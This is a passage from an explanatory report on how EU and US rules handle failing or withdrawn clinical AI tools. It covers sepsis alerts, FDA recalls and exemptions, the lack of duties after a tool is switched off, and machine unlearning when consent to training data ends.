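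The developer could release this version under a plan that requires only better overall sensitivity, but not under one that forbids a large drop in sensitivity for any important group. Blocking the release would mean that 75 more cases go unnoticed. The FDA has to settle that conflict when it approves the plan, perhaps years before anyone sees the figures. The test data can also be misleading, because if the old version's warnings prevented many cases of sepsis, the records will contain the same distortion whether the developer uses them for training or testing.

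### Recalls and software outside FDA control

In the United States, a medical device recall can be a correction or a removal, so a software update that fixes a dangerous fault can be a recall. Developers begin most recalls themselves, and must report a recall to the FDA within 10 working days if its purpose is to reduce a risk to health. If a device would probably cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the developer to stop distributing it and to tell hospitals to stop using it.

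These powers cover only medical devices, and Congress removed some decision support software from that category in 2016. To be exempt, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to health professionals, not patients.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

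In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to these conditions. It had expected exempt software to offer several options. It now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This spares developers from adding poor options just to make a list. It also lets more tools reach patients without a change control plan, injury reports to the FDA or the possibility of a recall.

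The chatbots that the FDA's advisers discussed in November 2025 could not use this exemption, because they advise patients directly. A sepsis alert would also be unlikely to qualify, since a nurse in an emergency has little time to examine its reasoning. Yet Epic's first sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance, so a tool's legal category does not always determine how the FDA treats it.

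### One failing model under both systems

The table shows who would have to act on the sepsis tool in the cases of Ruth and Tom. In January, the committee learned that the tool caught only 15% of sepsis cases on Ruth's ward, and Ruth died after that. In March, the hospital turned the tool off everywhere, and Tom died afterward. The table assumes that a company supplied the tool and, for the EU rules, that these events happen after August 2028.

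| Step | EU | US, if the tool is a regulated device | US, if the tool is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the tool | Hospital and developer | Developer, mainly through complaints | Nobody under device law |
| Act on the January report | Hospital must report the risk and suspend use | Hospital may suspend use | Hospital may suspend use |
| Report Ruth's death | Hospital tells the developer, which has 10 days to tell the device authority | Hospital has 10 working days to tell the FDA and the developer | Nobody under device law |
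| Correct the fault | Developer | Developer | Developer, if its contract requires it |
| Approve a retrained version | Developer if the change was planned, otherwise usually a notified body too | Developer if the plan covers it, otherwise the FDA if the change is significant | Developer |
| Report Tom's death | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The EU rules would probably have done more for Ruth than the US rules. If 15% counted as an unacceptable risk, the committee could not lawfully have kept using the tool after reading the January report. It likely would have counted, since the ward had given up its hand checks because of the tool. In the United States, keeping the tool would have broken no device rule, and Ruth's family would have had to rely on negligence law.

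The EU rules might have been worse for Tom. Article 26 refers to suspending the system but does not mention suspending it on only one ward. A hospital afraid of a fine could switch it off everywhere in January, two months earlier than in the example, and leave patients on the medical ward without a tool that was catching most cases there. The article also doesn't specify who decides when a suspension ends.

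### Whether anyone must protect patients after a removal

Neither the EU nor the FDA requires a hospital to replace the protection patients lose when it removes an AI tool. General duties of care still apply, but the rules on suspension don't mention manual checks, extra staff or a warning to patients. In memorandum M-25-21, the White House at least tells federal agencies to discontinue non-compliant AI "safely".

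Deaths like Tom's would also be missing from the incident reports. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. When a committee switches off a tool, the change is planned, and the tool can't malfunction afterwards. In the United States, hospitals report deaths that a device may have caused or contributed to, which would not normally include a death after the device was removed. Regulators will therefore collect evidence of the harm tools do in use, but hardly any of the harm done by removing them.

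EU device law comes closest to a duty to protect patients when a device is removed. Since January 2025, a manufacturer that expects to interrupt or stop supplying a device must normally give six months' notice if serious harm to patients is reasonably foreseeable. It must notify the authorities and the hospitals it supplies directly. If authorities treat the end of a software service as an end of supply, this notice would give a committee time to organise other checks. But the duty falls on manufacturers, so it doesn't apply when a hospital chooses to turn off a tool.

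In the United States, the FDA may not order a recall from hospitals if it finds that removing the device would be more dangerous than leaving it in use. Its rules on recall strategy also list the continued availability of essential products as a factor. Both provisions may lead the FDA to leave a flawed device in place, but neither requires anyone to help patients after a device is removed.

The EU has already accepted the reasoning needed for a stronger rule. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list "loss of function or availability" among possible system failures, along with wrong answers and drift, and state that preventing a protective response can endanger people. The Commission uses these ideas only to decide which components affect safety. Applied to Article 26, they would support requiring a hospital to have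 a substitute ready before it suspends a tool, or as soon as possible afterwards if the tool is too dangerous to leave on.

### When a model must forget data

A board may also have to retrain or retire a model that works well if permission to use some of its training data ends. Deleting a patient's record does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. In *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI*, Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026) propose that health services prepare to remove that influence through machine unlearning, which means changing a model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. This may be needed, for example, when a patient withdraws consent, an Indigenous community withdraws approval, a licence expires or records are found to be corrupted.

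Under the proposal, a designated authority, such as a clinical AI safety lead with a committee, would decide whether a request is legitimate, which models it affects and how much lost performance is tolerable. The authority would also choose whether to keep, restrict, roll back or suspend the model during the work. The new version would have to pass tests with limits set in advance. If it failed, the hospital could return to the old version, but that would restore the influence of the data the patient wanted removed. Porter and colleagues accept that retiring the model may sometimes be the only defensible option.

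Retraining from scratch without the data is the surest method, but it can take weeks for a large model. Faster methods adjust the existing model and may remove too little or too much. In one test on prostate scans, simple fine-tuning left intact much of the model's performance on the data it was supposed to forget. A skin cancer model made to forget one group's melanomas may lose too much and get worse at diagnosing other people with similar skin.

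A limit on average performance would not prevent that second kind of harm. Suppose the authority tolerates a two-point fall in sensitivity, and the affected group makes up 2% of patients with the disease. If sensitivity in that group dropped from 80% to 30%, overall sensitivity would fall by only one point, and the model would pass. Porter and colleagues call for checks on key subgroups, which could catch the drop if the authority set a separate limit for each. The authority would still have to choose between people who want their data removed and patients from the same community who rely on the model.

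The law gives the authority little guidance on removing data from a trained model. Nobody has tested in court whether the EU's right to erasure extends to a trained model, and the right to opt out under the European Health Data Space, a new system for sharing health records, applies only to future uses. Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance on change control plans sets a standard for proving that a model no longer retains particular data. If a vendor hosts the model, the hospital can't inspect its parameters, so the authority would have to rely on the vendor's evidence.
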